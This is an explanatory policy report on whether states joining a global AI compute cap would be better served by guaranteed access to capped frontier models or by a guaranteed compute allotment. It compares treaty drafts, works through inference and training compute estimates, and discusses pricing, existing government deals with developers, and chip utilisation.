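# Guaranteed access to frontier AI models or guaranteed compute: two ways to share AI under a global compute cap

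## What a global compute cap limits and what the two guarantees promise

A global compute cap is an internationally agreed limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Its proponents mostly want to prevent, or at least delay, AI that its makers could not control. Researchers and advocacy groups have published several draft treaties since 2023, but none is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles for such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist. *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey comparing such plans (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), still covers only proposals.

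A cap would bind every state that joined, but only a few, chiefly the United States and China, host companies that train the most capable models. The other states would give up the chance to catch up, and they might want something in return. They could ask for an access guarantee, which is a promise that they may use, on stated terms, the most capable models trained under the cap. Or they could ask for a compute guarantee, which is a promise of a stated amount of computing power to train and run their own models.

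### Compute, training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and rules for calculating with them. Doing those calculations takes compute, short for computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, and notes that models have consistently grown more capable as developers used more compute to train them.

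Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Treaty drafters measure hardware against the H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia that performs about 989 trillion of these operations a second. At full speed, a single H100 would take 32 years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. A thousand H100s would take twelve days, and somewhat longer in practice because real training runs never keep every chip busy.

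During training, a computer processes enormous quantities of text or images and adjusts the model's weights step by step. Inference comes afterwards, when the model answers questions or writes code with its weights fixed. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but models produce so many answers that most of the world's AI compute goes to inference, as Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024. A limit on training therefore leaves most AI compute unrestricted, at least in principle, which is why a treaty could cap compute and distribute it at the same time.

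Scher and colleagues leave inference largely free because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They add that once a model can do serious harm or automate AI development just by running, controls have to cover inference too. That assessment of models is more than a year old, which is a long time in this field. A treaty negotiated now might well have to restrict inference as well as training, and both guarantees would then come with narrower terms.

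### Why states can count chips

Data, algorithms and finished models are files that can be copied by anyone who has them, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes compute the easiest input to govern, because large clusters of chips draw a lot of power and are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, and inspectors can count them. The supply chain is also very narrow. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, three firms make the fast memory, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the advanced processors.

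Finding chips that have already left the factory is harder. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but it has matched only about 15% to a particular large facility. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify a data centre of around 10,000 H100s by its cooling towers. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a twelve-metre container. Hidden chips are therefore the main weakness of any cap. Chips that a state received under a compute guarantee would be much easier to track, because inspectors could follow them from the factory to their destination.

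### Where the proposals draw the line

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and requires states to regulate everything from 10^21 FLOP upwards. It bans possessing and using models above the ceiling as well as developing them, so as worded it would apply to models already in service.

Scher and colleagues keep the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for new models but let people keep using old ones. A model that predates the treaty may be trained further with up to 10^23 FLOP, enough to adapt it in many ways without rebuilding it. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The developer must report all of its training code and data beforehand and may use only techniques from an approved list. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must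 be in a declared and monitored facility. This rule helps enforce the ceiling on new models, because the drafters calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24.

Other proposals would allow much more compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in three from outside government: one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, one by Anthony Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti later wrote with co-authors. The table below compares these limits with those in the two drafts, with computing speeds converted into H100s at the rate given above.

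| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or oversight from | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | no figure; states report large concentrations of chips |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of older models) | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
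| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence from about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence from about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

The loosest ceiling is a thousand times the tightest, and much of the choice between the two guarantees depends on which is adopted. Scher and colleagues' ceiling, the tightest, is 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Under that ceiling, the best model a state could lawfully use might for some time be an old one that is already free to download, in which case a promise of access to newly trained models would be worth little. At 10^27, access would be worth much more, because a licensed developer (a company or public body with permission to train up to the cap) could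 put more than three hundred times DeepSeek-V3's compute into a model. Few other states could match that, whatever chips they received.

Some proposals reserve the largest training runs for one shared institution. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a treaty text by Tolga Bilge under which only an international laboratory may train models above 10^23 FLOP, and no one may exceed 2.5 × 10^25. The only licensed frontier developer would then be a public body, and an access guarantee would be a right to use its models. Scholefield and colleagues also found that treaty proposals generally set lower compute thresholds than national or regional law. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports starting at 10^26, but both let developers train larger models.

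All of these numbers would change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and Miotti's draft has the parties meet at least annually because the thresholds will have to be lowered. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body can immediately change a threshold for thirty days in an urgent case. Keeping the change after that requires the consent of both the United States and China. Others could therefore lower the limit on a state's training even if the state is guaranteed a certain amount of compute.

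### What the drafts offer to everyone else

A state without a frontier developer would take on many obligations under Scher and colleagues' treaty text. Within 120 days, it would have to locate every cluster above the 16-chip line on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. It would have to update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. It would also have to police its own AI researchers and open a suspected site within 24 hours if the treaty's Executive Council called for an inspection. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can amend the treaty if both agree. Other parties may submit recommendations.

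The two powers still need these other states. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would probably arrive within a couple of years. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), smaller states may all gain from common safety rules, but each has a reason to stay out if it thinks joining would stunt its own AI industry. The report suggests making benefits conditional on membership, and points to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers.

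The treaty drafts contain little detail on this point. Article VII of Miotti's text is a single sentence, in which each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world. It sets no quantity or deadline and names no body to carry it out. Other parts of the treaty are more specific, giving the order of magnitude of its thresholds and the city where its annual conference will be held.

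Scher and colleagues have no article on the subject at all. In their preamble the parties seek to preserve access to the benefits of AI, an echo of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose preamble affirms that all parties should have the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. The operative text is more reserved:

- Article VI gives sales of AI chips between parties a presumption of approval. This helps a state that has the money and can find a seller. The same article lets the Executive Council limit how many chips the world produces in a year, which could make sellers scarce.
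- For chip-making equipment there is no such presumption, and each transfer needs a consensus of the Executive Council.
- Article XIII, on the testing of models by the treaty's technical body, specifies that parties get no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it.

The closest thing to a promise is in an appendix that outlines a hypothetical sequence of stages leading up to the treaty. The second stage includes "pooled resource mechanisms" from which nations could benefit without running full programmes of their own.

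Scher and colleagues rely on exclusion to get states to join their treaty. Members may own and run large numbers of chips under supervision, while outsiders may not buy them and could also lose the right to rent them or to use members' models. Scher and colleagues expect this, together with American and Chinese influence and a growing fear of the technology, to bring in nearly every state. They may be right about states that share the fear, but a government that doesn't would be giving up some of its options in return for being allowed to keep buying what it could buy before.

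A guarantee has to add something that the market does not supply, such as a stable price or quantity, or continued service when political relations worsen. Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that the market may make a guarantee unnecessary, since the main American chatbots were already available in most countries in January 2025 without a treaty. But a commercial offer lasts only as long as the seller and the seller's government want it to. In June 2026, the United States suspended foreign customers' access to two models from the developer Anthropic.

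### What each guarantee would have to specify

Neither draft contains an access guarantee or a compute guarantee that a state could invoke, so the content of each guarantee has to be inferred from what it would need to work.

An access guarantee would cover capped frontier models, the most capable kind that a licensed developer may train under the treaty. It would have to specify which models qualify, how soon after release a state gets them, how much the state can use them, at what price, and for which purposes. The state would not need to train anything, and in the simplest version it would never hold the weights.

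A compute guarantee would need to specify an allotment, which could be a number of chips, chip-hours, or total FLOP. A number of chips is easy to verify, but Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips last only a few years, so a fixed stock would shrink unless someone replaced the old chips. Chip-hours on machines in another country avoid that problem but leave the machines under foreign control. Total FLOP is the most exact measure for training but a poor measure of day-to-day use. The size of the allotment is only one of many factors that determine how capable a model the state can train. Whichever measure is used, the state's own training runs stay under the cap. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, a serious national run would still need the signatures of two foreign inspectors, so the same chips would give the state less independence than they do today.

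### Which motive favours which guarantee

Dennis and colleagues sort the ways of sharing AI's benefits by what is shared. States can share resources for developing AI, including compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They can share access to finished systems through applications, through connections to a provider's computers, or by releasing the weights. Or they can share proceeds, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue. A compute guarantee belongs to the first class and an access guarantee to the second, but the distinction is not sharp, because a state that receives a model's weights still needs chips to run it.

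The report also separates three motives for sharing, and a state's motive should largely determine which guarantee it prefers. The first is economic growth and development. Access to models seems better when the aim is quick results across many public services. A health ministry that wants help with diagnosis, for example, needs a working model, and access spares it the cost of research and training. But shared compute can also contribute to growth by supporting local firms and producing systems for languages and problems that foreign developers neglect.

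The second motive is technological self-determination, which Dennis and colleagues define as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside control. A government that puts this first will lean towards compute, because a finished model already reflects its developer's choices. Yet GovAI researchers warn that sharing of any kind can deepen dependence. The giver may break its promise after the recipient has built its plans around the supply, or may attach conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use the giver's cloud services.

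The third motive, geopolitics, applies mainly to the states that provide the benefits. They can use benefits to win support for safety rules or export controls, or to secure markets for their own companies before a rival does. China's Global AI Governance Initiative names shared benefits among its principles, and in 2024 the United States announced a partnership with $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries. A state with these aims keeps more control if it offers access to a model on its own servers or rents out compute, which Dennis and colleagues describe as something a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw. It has less control over chips shipped abroad, which is a large part of their appeal to recipients.

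## How guaranteed access to a licensed model would be delivered

Suppose a treaty entitles a state to use capped frontier models, and a clerk in its pensions ministry asks one about a disputed claim. Before the clerk can get an answer, the state must have decided who counts as a user, set up a way to check, and either chosen a model or accepted the one the developer assigned. The question then goes through an API, a connection that lets software send requests to a model that stays on its provider's computers, and the provider must have chips free to process it. Someone must also pay for the processing and provide support when the service fails. When the developer later replaces the model with a newer one, the ministry has to check that the replacement still handles disputed claims correctly.

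Malta has built the first part of this chain. In May 2026, OpenAI and the Maltese government announced that citizens who complete a University of Malta course on AI can use ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, free for a year (OpenAI, 2026). A state agency, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, manages the distribution. Enrolment requires an account under the European Union's digital identity system, so the state can tell who is entitled (Quartz, 2026). A country without a reliable identity register would find even this step hard.

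### What the promise has to fix

A provider could keep a bare promise of "access to frontier AI" by offering last year's model with an hour's queue. To rule that out, the guarantee would have to settle at least these points:

- Which model the state gets. Product names go out of date quickly, so the text would do better to promise the most capable model that the developer offers to any customer.
- How soon after release. Government safety testers want models even before release, and the developer's home government may have views on that. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It has since reversed that decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).
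- How much use, counted in tokens, the pieces of text in which models read and write and providers bill.
- Who goes first at peak load. Most of a country's clerks are at their desks during the same hours, and so are the provider's other customers.
- The price, and whether it is a sum of money or a discount. Half off the list price is little protection if the developer can double the list price.
- Which capabilities the developer withholds, quite apart from its rules on use. OpenAI supplies its cybersecurity tool Daybreak Blue only to approved agencies, even within the US government.
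- How much notice the state gets before a price rise, a suspension or the retirement of a model. The treaty itself could also force a retirement, since a lowered ceiling under Miotti's draft could make a model in daily use unlawful.

The London think tank Chatham House similarly recommends that states that decide to rely on the United States or China sign bilateral agreements specifying access guarantees, data rules and the conditions for suspension. For states that prefer to spread their purchases, it suggests setting money aside and negotiating with alternative suppliers in advance.

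### The chips behind the promise

The terms on volume and priority require the most computing power, because each answer uses some. A state might have ten million users, each allowed 20,000 tokens a day, or roughly 15,000 words of questions, documents and answers combined. Reading a 300-page report once could take 150,000 tokens, more than a user's weekly allowance.

The model in this example has 100 billion active parameters, meaning the weights it uses for each token. Each weight takes about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 200 billion FLOP. The daily total follows in two steps:

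- 10 million users × 20,000 tokens = 2 × 10^11 tokens a day
- 2 × 10^11 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP = 4 × 10^22 FLOP a day

At that rate, the state would need 10^24 FLOP every 25 days to run the service. That is as much compute as the largest new training run allowed under Scher and colleagues' treaty.

Converting FLOP into a number of chips depends on which chip speed is used. NVIDIA's datasheet (2024) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. An asterisk indicates that this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips weights that are zero. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, which gives the 989 trillion that treaty drafters use. Someone who overlooked the asterisk would reserve half the chips needed.

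No chip runs at full speed all day. At 30% utilisation, an H100 performs about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the example needs about 1,560 of them.

A published test supports the assumption of 30% utilisation. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports on an open DeepSeek model running on 96 H100s, with separate machines for reading requests and writing answers. Each eight-chip machine read 52,300 tokens a second or wrote 22,300. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so these speeds correspond to about 49% utilisation for reading and 21% for writing. If speed falls in proportion to model size, the example would need about 1,600 chips for an even mix of reading and writing, fewer than 1,000 if users mostly fed in documents, and more than 2,000 if they mostly asked for long texts.

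All of this assumes that demand is even around the clock. If a country did all its work in ten hours, it would need about 3,700 chips during those hours and none for the rest of the day. Demand for real services varies less than that. On one day in February 2025, DeepSeek's service used 278 eight-chip machines at its busiest and 227 on average. A country in one time zone would probably fall between these two cases.

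Reserving separate chips for each state would be inefficient for small states. To write one token for one user, a chip has to fetch all the active weights from memory. In the example, these take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At the H100's memory speed of 3.35 terabytes a second, fetching them takes about 60 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.2. (The model is too big for one chip, but spreading it over several shortens both times by the same factor.) Providers therefore process hundreds of requests together, so that they all share one fetch. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that models like DeepSeek-V3 need even more simultaneous users. Different requests use different parts of its 671 billion parameters, and a large batch may need nearly all of them. A few thousand officials with their own chips would leave most of the capacity idle. A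 better contract for a small state would probably put its chips in a shared pool and give it first claim on a fixed amount of capacity.

Without some claim of this kind the guarantee is weak, because in a shortage the state queues with everyone else. Leicht, who writes about how middle powers should buy AI, points out in *Import Imperatives* that a country cannot stockpile AI capability, so the state cannot prepare for a shortage by building up a reserve before one. Leicht also warns that a developer short of chips may prefer to use them for its own training runs or for customers at home.

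A compute cap would make a promise of capacity somewhat easier to check. A pool of 1,560 chips is far above the 16-chip threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft, so it would have to be housed in a declared facility. The inspectors who look for illegal training there could also confirm that the chips exist. Counting chips would not show whether the state's requests go first, so the state would have to measure its own waiting times to check that.

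The contract also has to specify whether the state is owed chips or tokens. If the next model has three times as many active parameters, the same chips will produce about a third as many tokens, and a state that was promised chips bears the loss. A promise in tokens puts that risk on the developer, who decides how large the model is. But tokens are also an imperfect measure of useful work. A developer that cannot train a larger model may get better answers by letting the existing one reason for longer, which uses more tokens per question.

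### The channels that exist in late 2026

Leicht observes that most countries now import AI through consumer subscriptions, API calls and downloads of open models, and considers none of these a reliable source of a strategically important technology. Subscribers and API customers usually cannot enforce the terms of access or negotiate how the provider treats sensitive data. The sellers are young companies that are still experimenting with their prices and with which models they offer. Leicht proposes a framework agreement between a government and a developer. One part would cover the government's own use, and the other would set guarantees and conditions for private firms' contracts.

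OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments, resembles such agreements, but its commitments so far are limited. Malta's deal covers individual subscriptions for a year, and OpenAI's announcement specifies neither a volume of use nor any priority. OpenAI added Chile on 17 November 2026 with a memorandum on AI in public administration, training for civil servants and help for start-ups. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum is non-binding, contains no commitment to invest or buy, and leaves what each side will provide to be decided later. A US Commerce Department programme that helps American AI companies win business abroad supports the memorandum. Abu Dhabi went further the same month, signing four deals with OpenAI that cover permits and investments.

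The best-known agreement between governments is the UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal, signed in September 2025. Leicht calls it perhaps the closest thing yet to the layered arrangement he recommends. The deal's text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, provides for joint research and for promoting exports of chips, data centres and models, but no clause entitles Britain to use any model. Leicht may therefore have had in mind the £31 billion of company investment, mostly in AI infrastructure, that came with the deal. The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits no funds. Either side can leave, but must give 180 days' notice if the two cannot agree on a date.

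That notice period protected Britain very little. Under its terms, the memorandum takes effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal, and the United States had suspended it by December 2025. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that British officials said Washington had been pressing for trade concessions outside technology. Talks had restarted by February 2026, but in late October Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026) described the revival as partial. The two governments still disagree about Britain's tax on digital services and its online safety rules, and companies have abandoned some of the promised investment.

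OpenAI has offered firmer terms to its own government. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, from September 2026, describes a multi-year agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies. OpenAI waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user a month, halves the price of usage and extends the offer to state, local and tribal governments. According to a Korean news report, *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로* (정, 2026), the agreement runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028 and covers GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* announced similar terms for that state on 4 December. A foreign government with this contract would at least have a named model, a discount and an end date.

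| Channel | What it provides | Price | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription (ChatGPT Plus) | a chatbot for one person | $20 a month in May 2026 | on general sale |
| Commercial API | metered use from the customer's own software | a fee per token | on general sale |
| OpenAI and US government bodies | models including GPT-6 Astra | no licence fee, half price for usage | runs to 31 December 2028 |
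| OpenAI and Malta | ChatGPT Plus for a year after a course | free to the citizen | began in May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Chile | training, advice and trials in one ministry | no purchase commitment | non-binding, details to follow |
| UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal | joint research and export promotion | no funds committed | suspended in December 2025, partly revived |

### Price and subsidy

ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since its launch, the Miami Herald noted in May 2026. Dennis and colleagues calculated in January 2025 that a year's subscription cost at least 20% of average annual income in low-income countries, where income per head is $1,145 or less. Ten million subscriptions at that price would cost a state $2.4 billion a year.

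The chips cost far less than access at the retail price. DeepSeek valued its own machines at $2 per chip-hour in early 2025. At that rate, the 1,560 chips in the example would cost about $27 million a year, and the 3,700 needed for a ten-hour working day would cost about $65 million, or $6.50 per user. These figures exclude training, research and staff, which a developer also has to pay for. But they suggest that a state negotiating for millions of users should pay far less than the retail price.

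Dennis and colleagues consider three ways of lowering the price. The first is research into cheaper inference. Companies already have strong reasons to do this, so it is unclear how much public money would add. More efficient computing can also speed up the development of new models, so developers under a cap would get more capability from the same permitted compute. The GovAI report therefore favours research specific to inference.

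The second way is subsidy. Donors already pay for vaccines in poorer countries through Gavi, an international vaccine partnership. Exporting countries can also lend their customers the money. The Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million of financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, which would cover less than four months of chips in the cheaper version of the example. Constantin reports that the US government has since pushed for more federal financing of AI exports. Countries that lend this way usually favor their own companies.

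The third way is to charge poorer countries less, as Netflix and Microsoft do. Dennis and colleagues found no leading AI developer doing this on a sliding scale in January 2025, and saw two obstacles. Some developers were already selling at a loss to gain users, and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price. Malta's identity check would largely prevent such disguise. But a state that takes a cheap introductory offer still risks a price rise if the developer is selling at a loss. US federal agencies paid $1 a year for ChatGPT in a pilot that began in August 2025, and little more than a year later OpenAI replaced it with the contract at half the commercial price.

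### A common buyer for many states

Under a cap there would be few licensed developers, and a small state negotiating alone would struggle to get any of these terms. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines a body that could negotiate for many states at once, the Frontier AI Collaborative. This partnership of governments and companies would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to its members. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, contract with the leading developers, and set prices that poorer members could afford. It is modelled partly on Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts with vaccine makers and sometimes commits to buying a vaccine before it exists. Under Bilge's plan for a single international laboratory, the same institution could both develop and distribute the AI.

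Ho and colleagues give three reasons why the market may serve some societies badly. Private systems may not work well in those societies' languages or reflect their values, the price may be too high, and developers may limit deeper access to their models because they fear imitation. They also suggest, more tentatively, that states could earn membership by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI, which is close to the bargain a compute cap would need.

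They were less sure that it would work. Poorer societies face much deeper obstacles than a lack of access, and the Collaborative would need to spend heavily on education and infrastructure before many people could benefit. It would also be hard to spread general-purpose models without spreading dangerous capabilities, since users can imitate a model and thieves may copy its weights.

Another precedent they use is the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of uranium for states whose normal supply fails. Uranium can be stored in a warehouse for years, but an AI equivalent would need working chips that stand idle or can be switched from other work at short notice, along with a copy of a model's weights that the original developer cannot take back.

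## What a guaranteed amount of compute can train

A state that has its own chips doesn't need a reserve of someone else's, but it has to train a model itself. How good that model can be depends on the size of the state's compute allotment and what the state can add to it.

### Chips, cloud hours or a right to buy

A compute guarantee could take at least three forms. The provider could deliver chips, or it could grant hours on machines in a data centre that someone else runs. Alternatively, the treaty could license the state to buy chips up to a quota, without promising that anyone will sell them. The comparison below is based on draft rules and recent prices.

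Suppose the allotment is 1,500 H100-class chips, about the number needed to serve ten million users in the earlier example. They would cost about $47 million at 2025 prices and draw roughly 1.5 megawatts, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips.

| Form | What the state receives | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips | the hardware | a building, power, cooling, networking, storage, operators |
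| Cloud hours | up to 13 million chip-hours a year | a way to move data in and the finished model out, and chips to run the model once the hours end |
| Purchase quota | permission to buy | about $47 million, a willing seller, and everything that delivered chips need |

In every case the state also has to find training data, methods and people who can use them.

Chips wear out, which weakens a guarantee of delivered chips, even though it looks like the most solid kind. Scher and colleagues' treaty counts a broken chip as working until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction, and the same body must approve every transfer of a replacement. A state with 200 broken chips could therefore appear fully supplied on the register, so it would be better to guarantee working chips.

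Cloud hours have a different weakness. Training a large model takes many chips at once, on one fast network, for weeks, and 13 million hours scattered over the year and several sites can't be used that way. Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a family of open models, on Alps, a supercomputer that other researchers also use. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe how another project needed the whole machine for about two weeks, so training ran only at nights and weekends. The longest stage of the larger model's training ran in 65 separate segments, split up by scheduling windows and failures. Alps is a domestic public machine, and a foreign cloud provider with paying customers might be less accommodating. A promise of cloud hours should specify how many chips the state gets at once and for how long without a break.

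A quota requires the least of the other parties, who give up only the right to object. Treaty drafters would probably set it in H100-equivalents rather than chips, because a fixed number of chips provides more compute with each new generation of hardware.

### From chips to a trained model

Two formulas give a first estimate of what an allotment can train:

- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
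- FLOP supplied = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

The 6 is the sum of two operations per weight to process a token, as in inference, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, only the active parameters count.

At 40% utilisation, 1,500 chips supply 1,500 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, which is 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP a day. They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the strictest ceiling among the proposals, in a little over 19 days.

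| Training run | FLOP | Time on 1,500 chips at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14 days |
| The strictest ceiling | 10^24 | 19 to 20 days |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' ceiling | 10^25 | 6 to 7 months |
| The ceiling in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 | 53 years |

The runs with 15 trillion tokens correspond to the two sizes of the first Apertus release. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, put the larger one at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about 7% more than the formula gives, because the formula leaves out some calculations, such as those that relate each token to earlier ones. A state could not lawfully train that model under Scher and colleagues' ceiling or Miotti's 2023 draft, but it could under the three looser proposals. In *A Narrow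 Path* and Aguirre's plan, the run would be too small to need a licence, though a cluster of 1,500 chips would need one because of its speed.

Scher and colleagues limit further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, so starting from an existing model doesn't get around the strict ceiling. The Swiss team made Apertus 1.5 by training its first models further. The larger one was trained on about 2 trillion more tokens, which took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula, and the smaller on about 4 trillion, which took 1.9 × 10^23. Both upgrades would have been illegal, although training the smaller model from scratch would have been allowed. The technical body may authorise exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology, but the United States or China could veto them.

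### How busy the chips really are

The 40% utilisation assumed in these sums is optimistic. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report about 6 million chip-hours for the main run of the larger model, or 32% of the chips' nominal speed. They call the chip-hour figure an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and the loading of weights. With overheads included, they think the model would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is almost 9 million chip-hours, which lowers utilisation to 21%. On 1,500 chips, the four months in the table would become about eight.

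The upgrade to Apertus 1.5 was less efficient. The main training stages for the larger model took 1.5 million chip-hours and ran at about 16% of nominal speed by the same formula. Xu and colleagues attribute the lost time to starting jobs, saving and loading the model, and stalls before failures.

Part of this is specific to Alps, which limits each chip's power so that none can reach its nominal speed. Very large clusters also lose more time to communication, so a state with 1,500 chips would lose less time this way than the Swiss did with 4,096. But the Swiss had engineers who could trace a slowdown to a bug in a graphics driver, and who persuaded the manufacturers to help fix such faults. In one case, a limit in the network software slowed training on 1,024 chips roughly tenfold, but only after a restart from a saved copy. A first-time team could easily spend weeks on such a fault. For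 planning, 20 to 30% seems safer than 40%.

### Experiments, post-training and use

Before the final training run, developers try out designs and data mixtures on smaller models, and many of these trials fail. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from press reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than to final training runs or inference.

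The evidence so far suggests that latecomers do not skip most of these experiments by copying what works. Epoch AI found that final runs also made up a small share of research spending on compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that are behind the frontier. Because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, the imbalance is probably smaller in FLOP than in spending.

The best figures for a publicly funded model come from Apertus 1.5. The project was allocated 9 million chip-hours, and the production runs in its logs account for about 2 million, or 22%. The rest had to cover post-training, evaluation, trials of design choices and time when reserved chips sat idle. The 22% is rough because the logs miss some production phases and the project may not have used its full allocation. With 1,500 chips, it would take 56 days to use 2 million chip-hours and 250 days to use all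 9 million.

With 30% utilisation and 22% of the time spent on the final training run, 1,500 chips would give that run about 3 × 10^24 FLOP over a year, roughly as much as DeepSeek-V3 used and half as much as the larger Apertus. Assuming instead that the chips spend the whole year on a single run at 40% utilisation gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of six.

Inspection could slow the experiments further. At 40% utilisation, 1,500 chips take less than five hours to reach 10^22 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues require inspectors' approval for training runs above that threshold. Their definition of a training run also includes large-scale searches over training settings, so a batch of small experiments might count as one large one. A state that wanted to test an idea over a weekend would have to wait for approval. The Apertus team used a new activation function (one of the basic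 operations inside the network) and an uncommon method of adjusting the weights. Under the treaty, both would have had to be on the list of approved techniques before the team could use them.

Post-training follows the main training run and turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Some of it uses synthetic data, which is text that an existing model writes for the new one to learn from. Producing a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^12, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Chips run at lower utilisation when generating text than when training. At 20% utilisation, this would occupy the whole allotment for five or six days.

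The same chips also have to run the model for its users. Serving ten million users with a model of this size would take about 1,100 chips by the earlier estimate, which leaves 400 of the 1,500 for training a successor. A final run of 10^24 FLOP on 400 chips takes about 73 days even at 40% utilisation. A compute guarantee should therefore state separate amounts for training and for use. Otherwise, if the model becomes popular, serving it will use up the compute meant for research.

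### How long a fixed allotment takes to catch up

The same chips can train a better model each year because methods improve. In small tests, Hernández-Cano and colleagues made training 30 to 40% more efficient by changing the model's design and training method. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, saved more. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters that performed competitively with others of similar size while using up to ten times less training compute. Distillation requires a better model to learn from, so it helps a state follow others more than overtake them.

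Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and that the allotment supports a final run equal to a fraction f of the cap. After t years, the state's run is worth f × g^t times the cap in today's terms. It matches today's capped frontier model when f × g^t = 1. Solving for t gives:

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

For an allotment of 1% of the cap and a threefold yearly gain, t is 4.2 years.

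| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
| 2.5 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
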